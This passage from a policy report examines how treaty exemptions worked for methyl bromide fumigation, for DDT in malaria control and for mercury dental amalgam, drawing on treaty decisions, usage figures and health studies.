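|---|---|---|
| Why the use matters | Health, safety or the functioning of society | Losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption" |
| Who judges that | The Parties, with advice from the panel | The government making the request |
| Alternatives | None that is feasible and acceptable for health and the environment | The same, but also suited to the particular user, crop and circumstances |
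| Research into alternatives | Not a condition of the 1992 test | The government must show that research is under way |
| Emergencies | Up to 20 tonnes, after the secretariat consults the panel | Up to 20 tonnes on notification, with review afterwards |

The second row matters most because the Parties' expert panel has no mandate to assess whether a market would be disrupted, and Decision IX/6 does not define how large a disruption must be. The panel reviews only the alternatives, stocks, emissions and research, though the Parties still vote on each exemption.

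The US government defended this arrangement in its nomination, recalling that many countries had wanted to "phase out methyl bromide, and not agriculture". It also argued that the critical-use test was special because it required alternatives to be acceptable for health and the environment, but the essential-use test has the same requirement.

The list for 2005 illustrates what the looser test allowed. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* and the supplement in its *Decision XVI/2*, the Parties approved 250 tonnes for Italian cut flowers, 207 for American turfgrass and 68 for American smokehouse ham. Britain received 35 kilograms for spices and pappadums. It would be hard to call turfgrass critical for the functioning of society, but turf growers can lose money without methyl bromide.

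Decision XVI/2 also shifted the burden of proof. If the panel lacked a technical and economic justification for its recommendation, the Parties were to give "particular consideration" to the government's request. Weak evidence could therefore help the applicant, whereas under the essential-use procedure it hurt the applicant's case.

The panel reduced the requested quantities by recalculating them with maximum doses and expecting growers to use gas-tight film and mixtures with more chloropicrin. According to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), applying 400 kilograms per hectare of almost pure methyl bromide under ordinary plastic puts 39 grams of it on each square metre. Applying 200 kilograms per hectare of an equal mixture with chloropicrin under better film puts down only 10 grams. In trials, this lower dose was about as effective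 in many situations, so growers could cut their methyl bromide use by three-quarters and still fumigate.

For 2005, developed countries asked for 18,704 tonnes and received 86 percent of it.

### From 16,050 tonnes to nothing

The United States received an exemption for 9,553 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, about 60 percent of the total. PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, cites EPA data that put American use in 2002 at 7,674 tonnes, or 30 percent of the baseline. On those figures, the 2005 exemption was about 37 percent of the baseline, more than the country had used three years earlier.

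The European Union's 4,393 tonnes was about 23 percent of its 1991 use. Together the US and the EU held 87 percent of the authorised tonnage, equal to about 31 percent of their combined baselines. CFC inhalers, by comparison, had used about 1 percent of former world CFC production.

Some of the American amount had to come from stocks because the Parties capped new US production and imports at 7,659 tonnes, or 30 percent of baseline. But 30 percent was already the treaty limit in 2003 and 2004, so the ban of 1 January 2005 left the American limit almost unchanged.

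The US authorisation included 2,876 tonnes for tomatoes and 2,053 tonnes for strawberry fruit, together just over half of the total. Peppers and the melon and cucumber family accounted for about half of the rest. PAN North America names Florida's tomato farmers and California's strawberry growers as the main beneficiaries.

TEAP's figures show how the authorisations for developed countries then declined:

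| Year | United States (tonnes) | European Union (tonnes) | All developed countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 4,393 | 16,050 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 689 | 9,161 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 0 | 5,255 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 0 | 2,343 |
| 2013 | 562 | 0 | 611 |
| 2016 | 235 | 0 | 270 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2.85 |

American tomato growers received no allowance from 2013 onward, and American strawberry growers received their last for 2016. Developing countries, which had a 2015 phase-out date, needed far less. Three of them shared 333 tonnes that year, and South Africa received the last developing-country exemption, 19 tonnes for 2023.

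These figures somewhat overstate how quickly users switched, because some could use gas bought before the ban. TEAP suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of old stock remained unreported in 2024.

The last critical use was at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which raises runners, the young plants that fruit farms buy. The island has sandy soil and takes its drinking water from the ground, so the provincial government refused to allow chloropicrin alone. It did allow a mixture of methyl bromide and one-third chloropicrin, and annual well tests since 2015 had found neither gas. TEAP thought chloropicrin could have replaced methyl bromide there if the province had authorised it. The nursery turned to growing plants indoors without soil and might recover the capital cost by 2031.

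In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, the Parties granted Canada 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and recorded its promise not to request any for 2026. Canada's pesticide regulator announced in June 2025 that it was cancelling the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). The Parties have authorised no critical use for 2026, and TEAP (2026) received no new nominations that year.

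### Lobbying or difficult soils?

Environmental groups had warned that economic criteria would allow more fumigation, and PAN North America concluded that this had happened. On this view, the exemption stayed large because growers had influence in Washington.

There is some evidence for this. American law originally required methyl bromide production to end in 2001, but in 1998 Congress prohibited the EPA from ending it before 2005. The EPA then met with representatives of thousands of users before drawing up the first nomination. Such consultation is normal, though, and doesn't prove that pressure from growers raised any particular figure.

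The stocks are harder to justify. In 2003 the US government told the Parties that its "limited existing stocks" would probably run out during 2003 and 2004. American companies still held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the US authorisation for the following year, and 9,974 tonnes in 2005. TEAP points out that the owners were private firms that did not have to sell to critical users. But the Parties could have refused new production because of these stocks, as they had with halon.

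The comparison with Europe also weakens the growers' case. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* for 2005 allowed only 2,777 of the 4,393 tonnes that the Parties had approved, because the Commission found that adequate alternatives were available. The authorisation for Spanish strawberry farms fell from 556 tonnes in 2005 to almost none in 2007, when American strawberry farms were still allowed 1,476 tonnes.

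The US government replied that the alternatives weren't ready. FreightWaves' *U.S., 11 other countries will continue methyl bromide use in 2005* quotes a State Department statement that they had taken "much longer than anticipated to develop". The Department of Agriculture's research service had spent $135.5 million looking for them by 2002. The Parties partly agreed, recognising in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/3* that feasible alternatives existed for most uses, but not always in the circumstances of each nomination. American rules also capped how much 1,3-dichloropropene, one of the main substitutes, growers could apply within a township.

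Countries with much smaller requests provide better evidence of local difficulty. Australia's authorisation stayed near 30 tonnes a year for a decade, mostly for strawberry runners. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Parties accepted that growing runners without soil was feasible in many countries but not yet throughout Australia. Australia planned to cut back in 2023, but the regulator had not finished registering a replacement, and the nursery growers needed the full amount again. South Africa was phasing in a registered substitute for use in mills when TEAP reported that the substitute was a strong greenhouse gas.

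Alternatives failed or arrived late in some places, which explains why a few small exemptions lasted so long. This explains the size of the American exemption in 2005 much less well, given the stocks and how quickly Europe phased out methyl bromide. Growers' influence was probably part of the reason, and the test made that influence easier to exert because the growers' own government decided whether their market would suffer.

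### The exemption without a cap

The Parties never included quarantine and pre-shipment treatment in the phase-out. Quarantine treatment kills pests that a country wants to keep out, while pre-shipment treatment cleans cargo shortly before export to meet official requirements. Governments must report how much methyl bromide they use for these treatments, but they don't need the Parties' approval. The exemption has no quantity limit or end date.

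Reported quarantine and pre-shipment use was about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, according to TEAP's 2026 assessment. That was roughly 2,000 times the critical-use authorisation for the same year, and no critical use remains in 2026. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) described quarantine and pre-shipment use as fairly constant at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, with 17 countries responsible for about 94 percent. The uncapped quarantine and pre-shipment exemption has therefore probably been larger than the critical-use exemption since about 2007.

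Agricultural trade grew over the same period. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, cites preliminary data suggesting that use per unit of trade may have fallen.

TEAP estimates that 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year still reach the air from quarantine and pre-shipment treatments or from unknown sources. The amount in the atmosphere has barely fallen since 2019. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) concluded that eliminating quarantine and pre-shipment emissions would speed the recovery of the ozone layer. People near ports are also exposed. Monitors by a school in Long Beach, California, measured an average of 2.1 parts per billion, about twice the safety threshold.

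Exporters often cannot switch from methyl bromide on their own, because the importing country sets the treatment. India, for example, requires logs from Uruguay to be fumigated with the gas before they leave. *Safeguarding Australian exports of logs from future withdrawals of methyl bromide* (McFarlane, Mattner and Porter, 2025) calls it critical to Australia's log exports. The timber industry funded that work, but exporters do depend on the gas wherever the importing country accepts no other treatment. Quarantine officers also have good reason to be cautious, because a foreign beetle can do lasting damage once it is established.

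TEAP expects many countries to need methyl bromide against specific quarantine pests for a long time. For pre-shipment treatment, it considers several alternatives safer and at least as effective, and it suggests that the Parties limit that part of the exemption.

Another weakness is that Parties differ on which uses the exemption covers. Only the United States classifies fumigation of nursery soil before planting as quarantine or pre-shipment use. Other countries had to justify this use under the critical-use procedure, as Canada did for its strawberry nursery, including the final 2.85 tonnes. American nurseries may have used as much as 1,476 tonnes under the uncapped exemption in 2009, equal to about a third of that year's US critical-use authorisation. Use seems to have declined since, but TEAP has no accurate figures.

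Some countries have made large cuts without any treaty limit. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014, but only 2 tonnes in 2023, after switching to heat. New Zealand went from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. Stricter exposure limits there pushed fumigators to capture the gas after use, which doubled the cost and made it worthwhile to strip bark from logs instead. Exporters to China also began treating logs with phosphine in ships' holds. But some of New Zealand's use only moved abroad, because some logs are now treated with methyl bromide on arrival in India.

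The supply of methyl bromide may shrink before the Parties act. The only American producer has announced it will stop making the chemical at the end of 2026, and the United States and India together produce more than three-quarters of the world's supply.

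## DDT for malaria control

The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, lets its member states make and use DDT against insects that carry disease, with no limit on quantity and no end date. This exemption has lasted because malaria mosquitoes in some regions have become resistant to the insecticides that might replace DDT, whereas the uncapped exemption for methyl bromide has lasted because importing countries insist on the gas. India, by far the largest user of DDT, used 3,092 tonnes in 2014.

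### How a sprayed wall stops malaria

In indoor residual spraying, teams go from house to house before the malaria season and coat the inside walls with insecticide, typically one or two grams of DDT per square metre. This works because many malaria mosquitoes bite people indoors at night and then rest on a wall to digest the blood. A mosquito resting on DDT absorbs it through its feet, and the chemical keeps the insect's nerves firing until it dies. The malaria parasite usually needs ten days or more to mature inside a mosquito, so a mosquito that dies soon after biting an infected person never passes the disease on.

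DDT also repels mosquitoes. Some stay out of a sprayed house, and others leave before they have bitten anyone.

DDT lasts more than six months on an indoor wall, according to *Global Fight against Malaria*, so two rounds of spraying a year are enough. This made it cheaper and simpler than the other products available in 1955, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate malaria. In India, cases fell from 75 million to a few thousand within a few years.

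DDT's chemical stability keeps it effective on sprayed walls but makes it dangerous elsewhere. *Potential Risks to Human Health Caused by the Use of Pesticides* explains that DDT breaks down quickly in sunlit air but slowly in soil, and that it dissolves much better in animal fat than in water. Animals therefore store it, and their predators accumulate more. It also evaporates in warm places and settles in cold ones, so some of it ends up far from regions with malaria. An insecticide that broke down within a week would avoid most of these problems but would have to be resprayed weekly.

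### A register instead of an application

The treaty lists chemicals that its Parties must eliminate in one annex and chemicals that they must restrict, including DDT, in another, Annex B. According to GGKP's *Alternatives to POPs, Annex B* (2024), a training course produced with UNEP, a Party that wants to make or use DDT notifies the treaty's secretariat, which adds the country to a public register "forthwith". No panel examines the request and no other government votes on it.

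A registered country may use DDT only against disease-carrying insects, only under WHO guidelines, and only if it has no "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives". The country decides whether it has any, which makes this an almost purely user-judged exemption. The test also includes price, unlike the American rules for removing CFC inhalers.

Two checks limit this freedom. Every three years, each user must report how much DDT it used, under what conditions, and how this fits its strategy against disease. The Conference of the Parties (COP), where member states take decisions, must also evaluate whether DDT is still needed, at least every three years and in consultation with the WHO. A group of experts prepares these evaluations. In practice the COP meets every two years, and the latest reports, due in June 2026, covered 2024 and 2025.

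The Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes*, which reproduces the register, lists thirteen Parties: Botswana, Eritrea, Eswatini, Ethiopia, India, Mauritius, Micronesia, Namibia, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Not all of them spray DDT. Botswana switched to other insecticides in 1998, partly because it couldn't get good-quality DDT and partly because people complained that it stained their walls. It registered anyway, in case the country was invaded by a mosquito species that it believed only DDT could kill. Senegal's entry only keeps the option open. Mauritius told the secretariat in 2007 that it was spraying about 1.5 tonnes a year at its port and airport.

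The register also misses some users. *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017) found that some Parties known to use DDT had never registered. Only India, Mozambique and South Africa reported any use for 2012 to 2014, although independent publications pointed to continued spraying in Botswana, Gambia, Namibia, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Zimbabwe. The paper estimates that those five countries together used about 150 tonnes a year, or about 4 percent of the world total, so the missing reports probably did not distort the overall trend much. But they make it hard for the COP to judge whether a particular country still needs DDT.

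### Who makes it and who sprays it

| | Earlier average (tonnes a year) | 2008–2014 average (tonnes a year) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World production | 5,144 (2003–2007) | 3,491 | −32% |
| World use | 5,388 (2001–2007) | 3,772 | −30% |

These figures, from van den Berg and colleagues, are for the active ingredient. The share of use that remains after a phase-out is harder to define for DDT than for CFCs, because countries banned DDT on farms at different times over several decades, many of them before the treaty existed. About 70 percent of DDT use remained in the later period if the baseline is the first years of the treaty. By comparison, world use of CFCs in inhalers fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1990s and 2009.

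India accounted for 84 percent of world DDT use from 2001 to 2014, so world totals mostly reflect Indian decisions. India also sprayed against sandflies, which spread visceral leishmaniasis, or kala-azar, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal without treatment. By 2014 leishmaniasis control accounted for an estimated 42 percent of world DDT use, up from 19 percent in the previous decade. But sandflies became resistant as well, which was first reported in 1993 according to *The story of elimination of visceral leishmaniasis (kala-azar) in India*. The Indian programme later changed to alpha-cypermethrin, a pyrethroid, which is a synthetic insecticide modelled on a natural one in chrysanthemums. By 2024 GGKP described malaria control as the only remaining use of DDT.

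In Africa, DDT use rose until 2009 as donors paid for more spraying, then fell when Ethiopia, Eritrea and Zambia found that their mosquitoes were resistant to it. Ethiopia's use fell from a peak of 1,350 tonnes a year to none. All three countries are still on the register.

North Korea used at least 155 tonnes of DDT a year in the early 2000s, more than 90 percent of it in farming and forestry. The treaty doesn't permit those uses, so this was non-compliance.

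China stopped making DDT in 2008 and exporting it in 2010. That left Hindustan Insecticides, an Indian state company, as the world's only registered manufacturer. According to UNEP, the company committed to phasing out production by 2024, but GGKP still listed it as the sole producer that year.

### South Africa gives up DDT and takes it back

South Africa began using DDT against malaria in 1946 and was spraying the whole malaria area by 1958. In 1996 the provinces of KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga stopped using it because residents disliked it (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti et al., 2012, *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010*). They switched to pyrethroids, which was reasonable on the available evidence because one pyrethroid, deltamethrin, had proved as effective as DDT at the time.

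From 1971 to 1996, South Africa rarely recorded more than 10,000 malaria cases a year. Cases began to climb steeply in 1997. In 2000 there were 63,663 cases and 453 deaths, most of them in KwaZulu-Natal.

Researchers then found *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that South Africa had eliminated with DDT, resting inside houses freshly treated with pyrethroids. Between 11 and 50 percent of the mosquitoes they caught were resistant to the pyrethroid permethrin, and about one in twenty carried infectious malaria parasites. DDT killed all the mosquitoes tested.

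The resistant mosquitoes probably came from Mozambique, where the species had remained common. *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control* (Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues, 2007) reports that Mozambique had also replaced DDT with a pyrethroid in 1993 and that resistance appeared quickly. Mozambique dropped the pyrethroid in 2000 and returned to DDT in 2005.

South Africa went back to DDT in 2000. It did so only in traditional houses and kept pyrethroids for the rest, according to *Indoor collections of the Anopheles funestus group*. The numbers then fell very fast:

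| Year | Cases, South Africa | Cases, KwaZulu-Natal | Deaths, South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 63,663 | 41,786 | 453 |
| 2001 | 25,731 | 9,473 | 114 |
| 2010 | 6,741 | 380 | 66 |

South Africa stopped using DDT, malaria returned, and the country then resumed using DDT. Several other things changed at almost the same time, so this sequence does not isolate the effect of DDT.

Apart from the spraying, the most important change was in treatment. KwaZulu-Natal had been using sulphadoxine-pyrimethamine, and by 2000 about 80 percent of parasites there were resistant to it. Patients whose drugs failed stayed infectious for longer, so mosquitoes had more chances to pick up the parasite. In 2001 the province switched to artemether-lumefantrine, which worked. *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa* (Duffy and Mutabingwa, 2005) credits both the spraying and the new drug with a fall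 in malaria of more than 99 percent over three years. South Africa, Mozambique and Swaziland also began joint malaria control across their borders, which would have reduced the number of infected people and mosquitoes coming in.

The rise also has competing explanations. *Changes in malaria morbidity and mortality in Mpumalanga Province, South Africa* attributes the province's peak in 2000 to floods. Cases there had already grown from 1,206 in 1987 to 11,171 in 1999, and at least part of that growth may have preceded the change of insecticide.

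The change of insecticide was very likely a major cause of the epidemic, with drug resistance making it much worse. The mosquito species had disappeared under DDT and came back after the switch, and researchers found it alive on walls sprayed with the replacement insecticide. Nobody can say exactly how much of the epidemic the loss of DDT caused.

South Africa could reverse its decision within months of finding the resistant mosquitoes because other countries still made DDT and no law prevented it. The episode became a main argument for the exemption in the Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted the following year. But it is a poor guide to most of the DDT use that the exemption covers, because South Africa used only 18 tonnes in 2014, less than 1 percent of India's total.

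### Did a ban cause millions of deaths?

No worldwide ban on DDT for public health has ever existed, although some critics of environmental regulation claim that a ban on DDT killed millions of people by letting malaria return. The United States cancelled most uses in 1972 but exempted public health. South Africa kept spraying for another 24 years, India never stopped, and the Stockholm Convention explicitly permits DDT for public health.

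A more careful version of the claim is that lawsuits, public pressure and reluctant donors kept DDT out of countries that could legally have used it. This has some support. Uganda's High Court prohibited its use in 2008, the year the country had planned to spray. Van den Berg and colleagues examined reports from 108 countries and found that 68 percent had laws against using DDT in public health, though many of those countries presumably have little or no malaria. South Africa's 1996 decision shows that public dislike of a chemical can contribute to deaths even when the chemical is legal.

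But an estimate in the millions requires much more than this. The WHO estimated 781,000 malaria deaths in 2009 alone, so the total since 1972 runs to tens of millions. Blaming a ban for them assumes that tropical Africa could have sprayed nearly every house year after year, and that the mosquitoes would have stayed susceptible to DDT. India's experience counts against both assumptions, because its malaria cases rose again to more than six million in 1976 even though it kept spraying DDT on a huge scale. The WHO's eradication campaign had also largely left out tropical Africa, where most malaria deaths occur, and it ended in 1969, before the American ban.

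Some places gave up DDT too early and people died as a result, probably hundreds of them in South Africa. The evidence does not support a figure in the millions.

### What could replace DDT now

By 2024 the WHO had approved 27 other products for spraying walls. This sounds like plenty of choice, but 19 of them are pyrethroids, the family that failed in South Africa and to which mosquitoes across Africa are now widely resistant. The other eight contain only three further types of active ingredient:

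- Bendiocarb, a carbamate (two products). The main malaria mosquitoes of southern Africa have become resistant to carbamates too.
- Pirimiphos-methyl, an organophosphate (two products). It still killed resistant mosquitoes in much of the region, but van den Berg and colleagues describe organophosphates as much more expensive than DDT.
- Clothianidin, a neonicotinoid, alone or mixed with a pyrethroid (four products). It attacks a different part of the insect's nervous system from DDT and pyrethroids.

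DDT's advantage in duration over its substitutes has narrowed. The WHO estimates that most pyrethroids remain effective on a sprayed wall for three to six months, the slow-release form of pirimiphos-methyl for four to six, and clothianidin for up to eight. In a place with one short malaria season, one round of any of these may be enough. Where transmission continues all year, programmes must pay spray teams for each additional round.

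DDT itself has become less dependable. In southern Malawi, it killed only 69.9 percent of *Anopheles funestus* mosquitoes in tests in 2014, according to *Rise of multiple insecticide resistance in Anopheles funestus in Malawi*. Organophosphates were the only insecticide class to which the mosquitoes showed no resistance.

Whether DDT can replace a failed pyrethroid depends on how the mosquitoes resist it. In South Africa they mainly used enzymes that broke down pyrethroids but did not protect them against DDT. Another form, knock-down resistance, changes the nerve channel that both insecticides act on, so mosquitoes with it can survive either one. *Discovery of knock-down resistance in the major African malaria vector Anopheles funestus* reports the first case in this species, in Tanzania. The researchers suspect that old DDT, much of it imported for farming, may have selected for the mutation.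 If the mutation spreads, DDT will lose much of its value as a reserve.

Countries can slow resistance by using several insecticides at once. South Africa sprays DDT in some houses and pyrethroids in others. A parliamentary record published by People's Assembly after Cyclone Eloise struck in 2021 gave this as one reason to keep DDT. The other was the expected rise in malaria after the storm and the Covid-19 pandemic.

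Treated bed nets do a similar job without coating the walls, but most have relied on pyrethroids. Newer nets add a second chemical. LSHTM's *Next-generation mosquito nets cut malaria cases among children by up to 43%* reports on a trial of such nets and quotes researcher Raphael N'Guessan as saying that West Africa urgently needs additional measures.

The WHO recommended a first malaria vaccine in 2021 and a second, R21, in 2023. R21 prevented about three-quarters of cases over a year in trials where children received it just before the malaria season. But the vaccines are for young children, require several doses, and become less protective over time. They also do little to stop mosquitoes from infecting everyone else. In districts like those in KwaZulu-Natal, where adults have little immunity, vaccines would add to spraying rather than replace it.

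Some substitutes have environmental problems of their own. In a screening that GGKP summarises, bifenthrin, a pyrethroid, met the treaty's numerical thresholds for both persistence and build-up in living things. Nearly all the alternatives were highly toxic to aquatic life. The screening only compared each chemical with the thresholds and did not establish that any belongs under the treaty. Still, a country that replaces DDT with bifenthrin may later have to replace bifenthrin too.

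### Health in sprayed homes

People in sprayed houses breathe in and swallow DDT in dust for months after spraying, and they have far more of it in their blood than people elsewhere. Pregnant women are the main concern, because DDT and its breakdown product DDE cross the placenta and can interfere with hormones.

Two studies from Limpopo, the South African province on the border with Zimbabwe, examined this directly. *DDT and urogenital malformations in newborn boys in a malarial area* (Bornman et al., 2010) compared boys whose mothers had lived in sprayed villages with boys whose mothers had not, 3,310 newborns in all. About 11 percent of them had a malformation of the genitals or urinary tract, a category that included undescended testicles. The odds were 33 percent higher for boys from sprayed villages, with a confidence interval from 4 to 72 percent. If spraying was the cause, this would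 mean two or three more affected boys in every hundred.

This study classified mothers by village and did not measure the DDT in their blood. This is a weakness because sprayed villages are the ones with malaria, and they may differ from unsprayed villages in poverty, diet or other pesticides. The lower end of the interval is also close to no effect.

Brenda Eskenazi and colleagues (2018), in *Prenatal Exposure to DDT and Pyrethroids for Malaria Control and Child Neurodevelopment*, followed 752 mothers and their children. They measured DDT and DDE in the mothers' blood and traces of pyrethroids in their urine, then tested the children's development at ages one and two. Higher DDT levels were not associated with significantly lower scores on any scale, but higher pyrethroid levels were associated with significantly lower social-emotional scores at age one. These scores were about half a point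 lower for a tenfold increase in exposure, on a scale where the average is 10. The difference is small, and the researchers tested many combinations of chemicals and scores, so some of the links may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that switching from DDT to a pyrethroid doesn't remove the risk to children.

Other research links DDT to liver cancer and DNA damage, though much of it concerns people exposed through farming or manufacture. The evidence as a whole justifies replacing DDT wherever another insecticide works, but it is much too weak to justify leaving houses unsprayed during an epidemic like that of 2000, when malaria was killing hundreds of people a year.

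UN monitoring shows that DDT levels in people and the environment have fallen since 2004, according to Down To Earth's *DDT levels have declined in humans, environment since 2004*.

### The dispute over a deadline

In 2011 Switzerland proposed that the Parties end the use of DDT by 2020, and the EU wanted the next COP to set a timeline. India and the African states refused, and the WHO agreed with them. This account comes from *AFM Observations on the 5th Conference of Parties of the Stockholm Convention* (2023) by Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigns for DDT and accuses the EU, without offering evidence, of serving companies that sell patented insecticides. But its description of the positions fits the outcome, since the COP set no date and concluded that countries relying on DDT "may need to continue such use" until locally appropriate and cost-effective alternatives were available.

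The Belarus Ministry of Natural Resources (2022) reported that the treaty's expert group reached the same conclusion eleven years later, in November 2022, in almost identical words. In 2020, however, the group had concluded that the time had come for "additional steps towards a focused phasing out of DDT".

The COP followed that advice cautiously. In 2022 it began consulting the registered countries about a possible phase-out plan. At its 2025 meeting, many countries, particularly in Africa, said they still needed DDT and could not give it up by 2025, according to IISD's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). The resulting decision, SC-12/2, again set no end date, but it described the continued need as "justified only in a few specific settings", a limit missing from the 2011 conclusion. It also encouraged users to adopt other sprays and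 newer nets, and extended the consultations.

Supporters of a deadline for DDT can point to CFC inhalers. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol found that substitutes alone did not bring about a full switch, and progress sped up once countries had to name an end date. A deadline also gives manufacturers reason to expect a market for substitutes and gives health ministries a date to plan around. IPEN, an international network of environmental groups, has long campaigned for an end to DDT and argues that countries can reduce malaria without it.

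Opponents of an end date for DDT reply that mosquitoes can become resistant to a substitute insecticide, whereas asthma does not become resistant to a new inhaler. A country might switch in good faith, as South Africa did, and find four years later that the substitute has failed. They also object that rich countries without malaria would be setting the date for poor countries that have it. Money is also part of the disagreement. UNEP lists a $9.5 million project to demonstrate alternatives to DDT in fifteen African countries, whereas the ozone treaty's fund approved $52.2 million for inhalers alone.

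The objection about resistance is a good argument against a final ban everywhere on one date, but a weaker one against asking each country to show, every few years, that its own mosquitoes survive the alternatives and die from DDT. The treaty has never made this a condition of staying on the register.

The consultations have had some effect even without a deadline. Of the eighteen Parties on the register at the start of 2023, Madagascar, the Marshall Islands and Yemen withdrew that year, and Venezuela and Mozambique withdrew in 2024. The Stockholm Convention's *Intersessional Process of consultations with Parties in the DDT register* credits the meetings with several of these withdrawals. But the withdrawals did little to reduce DDT use, since Madagascar had not used any since 2005 and Mozambique had reported only 12 tonnes in 2014. A country can also rejoin the register by writing to the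 secretariat.

The consultations continued in Geneva in May 2026 with EU funding, and the expert group met there in September to review the need for DDT again. The COP will take up the question in 2027. For the remaining users, the one Indian manufacturer's decision may matter more, since permission to spray DDT does little for a country that cannot buy it. Botswana had that problem in 1998, even though there was still more than one producer.

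## Mercury in dental fillings

In November 2025 the Parties to the Minamata Convention, the treaty on mercury, agreed to end the manufacture and trade of dental amalgam by 2034, but dentists may go on using it for any patient they judge to need it. The decision about whether mercury fillings are still needed will therefore soon rest with individual dentists, whereas governments make that decision for DDT.

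### What amalgam is and where its mercury goes

Amalgam is a powder of silver, tin and copper bound by liquid mercury, which makes up about half its weight. The mercury keeps the mixture soft enough to take the shape of the cavity before it stiffens, according to Science Norway's *Are mercury dental fillings really that dangerous?*

Dentists have used amalgam since the 1800s because it is cheap, goes in quickly and survives years of chewing. It also tolerates some saliva while it sets. Composite, the main substitute, is a resin filled with fine glass particles. The dentist has to keep the tooth dry, bond the resin to it and usually harden it in layers under a lamp, which is difficult with a small child who won't keep still. *Dental Amalgam Set to Be Phased out by 2034* (Shetty, 2025) lists glass ionomer (a cement), ceramics and gold as other alternatives.

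An average filling contains about 0.6 grams of mercury. Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win* cites a WHO warning that this amount can make 100,000 litres of water unsafe to drink. That would require all the mercury to dissolve, but hardened amalgam releases it slowly.

Some mercury leaves the clinic at once, when dentists drill out old fillings or throw away what is left over from new ones. The rest stays in the patient's mouth, often for decades, until cremation vaporises it or burial puts it in the ground. In *Developing National Plans* (2019), the Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of environmental organisations, also traces dental mercury through incinerators, landfills and sewage sludge spread on fields.

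A ban on new amalgam fillings does not remove the mercury already in mouths and drains. In *Swedish experiences*, a plan by the Swedish Chemicals Agency, Norrbäck, Fransson and Nylander (2019) estimate that Swedish teeth contain about 40 tonnes of mercury and that 74 percent of adults still have amalgam fillings. Amalgam was the largest single source of mercury in the country's sewage sludge, even though every clinic had had a separator to catch it in waste water since 1985. One project recovered 16 kilograms of mercury from 60 dental facilities, or roughly 440 fillings' worth from each.

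### Harm to patients and the quality of substitutes

Fillings give off small amounts of mercury vapour, and mercury can damage the nervous system. Two research teams therefore ran randomised trials in children and published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2006.

David Bellinger and colleagues followed 534 American children for five years, starting when they were 6 to 10 years old. Those with amalgam fillings had more mercury in their urine than those with composite fillings. Their IQ scores rose by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.1 in the composite group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Timothy DeRouen and colleagues followed 507 children in Lisbon for seven years and found no significant differences in memory, attention, coordination or the speed of nerve signals.

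These trials make it unlikely that amalgam does substantial harm to schoolchildren. They did not cover unborn children or dental staff. Dental staff are exposed to mercury mainly by working with amalgam, according to the Norwegian Knowledge Centre for the Health Services' *Mercury exposure among dental personnel*. The environmental argument for a ban is stronger, and the Norwegian government used it to justify its own ban.

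The Lisbon trial also showed that composite fails sooner. After seven years, 94.4 percent of the amalgam fillings had survived, compared with 85.5 percent of the composite ones. The difference was mostly due to new decay beside the composite. Helen Worthington and colleagues combined the two trials, covering about 3,000 fillings, in a 2021 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Composite fillings were 1.89 times as likely to fail (confidence interval 1.52 to 2.35), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty. Dentists placed many of these fillings in the late 1990s, and composites have improved since, so the gap may be smaller today.

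The Zero Mercury Working Group (2025) told governments that mercury-free fillings "perform as well", a stronger claim than the trials support. A filling that fails a few years earlier can still be an acceptable substitute if the patient can easily see a dentist again, but where dentists are scarce or expensive, the patient may lose the tooth. The FDI World Dental Federation, which represents national dental associations, warned in 2022 that a premature deadline would lead to more extractions.

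### A menu of measures with no end date

Governments adopted the Minamata Convention in 2013 and named it after a Japanese city where mercury waste from a chemical plant had poisoned thousands of people who ate local fish. It now has 153 Parties. The convention bans making or trading many products that contain mercury, such as batteries, lamps and thermometers, after a set year.

Governments agreed only to phase down amalgam. The treaty offers nine measures and requires each Party to take at least two. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/3* (2025) reproduces the list, which includes promoting research on alternatives, discouraging insurance that favours amalgam, and allowing amalgam only in pre-measured capsules. A government could meet its obligation without limiting how much amalgam dentists use, by setting a goal for preventing tooth decay and encouraging dental schools to teach the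 alternatives.

The Parties tightened these rules in March 2022. They barred dentists from using bulk mercury and told governments to exclude amalgam, or at least recommend against it, for baby teeth, patients under 15, and pregnant or breastfeeding women. Dentists could still use amalgam for those patients if they judged it necessary.

African governments had proposed an end date for amalgam, but the Parties could not agree on one in 2023 either, as IISD reported. Countries that still allowed amalgam only had to report on their progress every four years. According to the Minamata Convention's *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), the Parties postponed two parts of the African proposal to their next meeting: a ban from 2030, and a measure to exclude amalgam from government insurance or reduce its use there.

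### The negotiation of November 2025

The Parties met in Geneva from 3 to 7 November 2025. On DDT, African states had resisted a deadline, but on amalgam they led the campaign for one. The main positions were:

| Who | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| African Group | End amalgam in 2030 | With porous borders and weak laws, the region could become a dumping ground |
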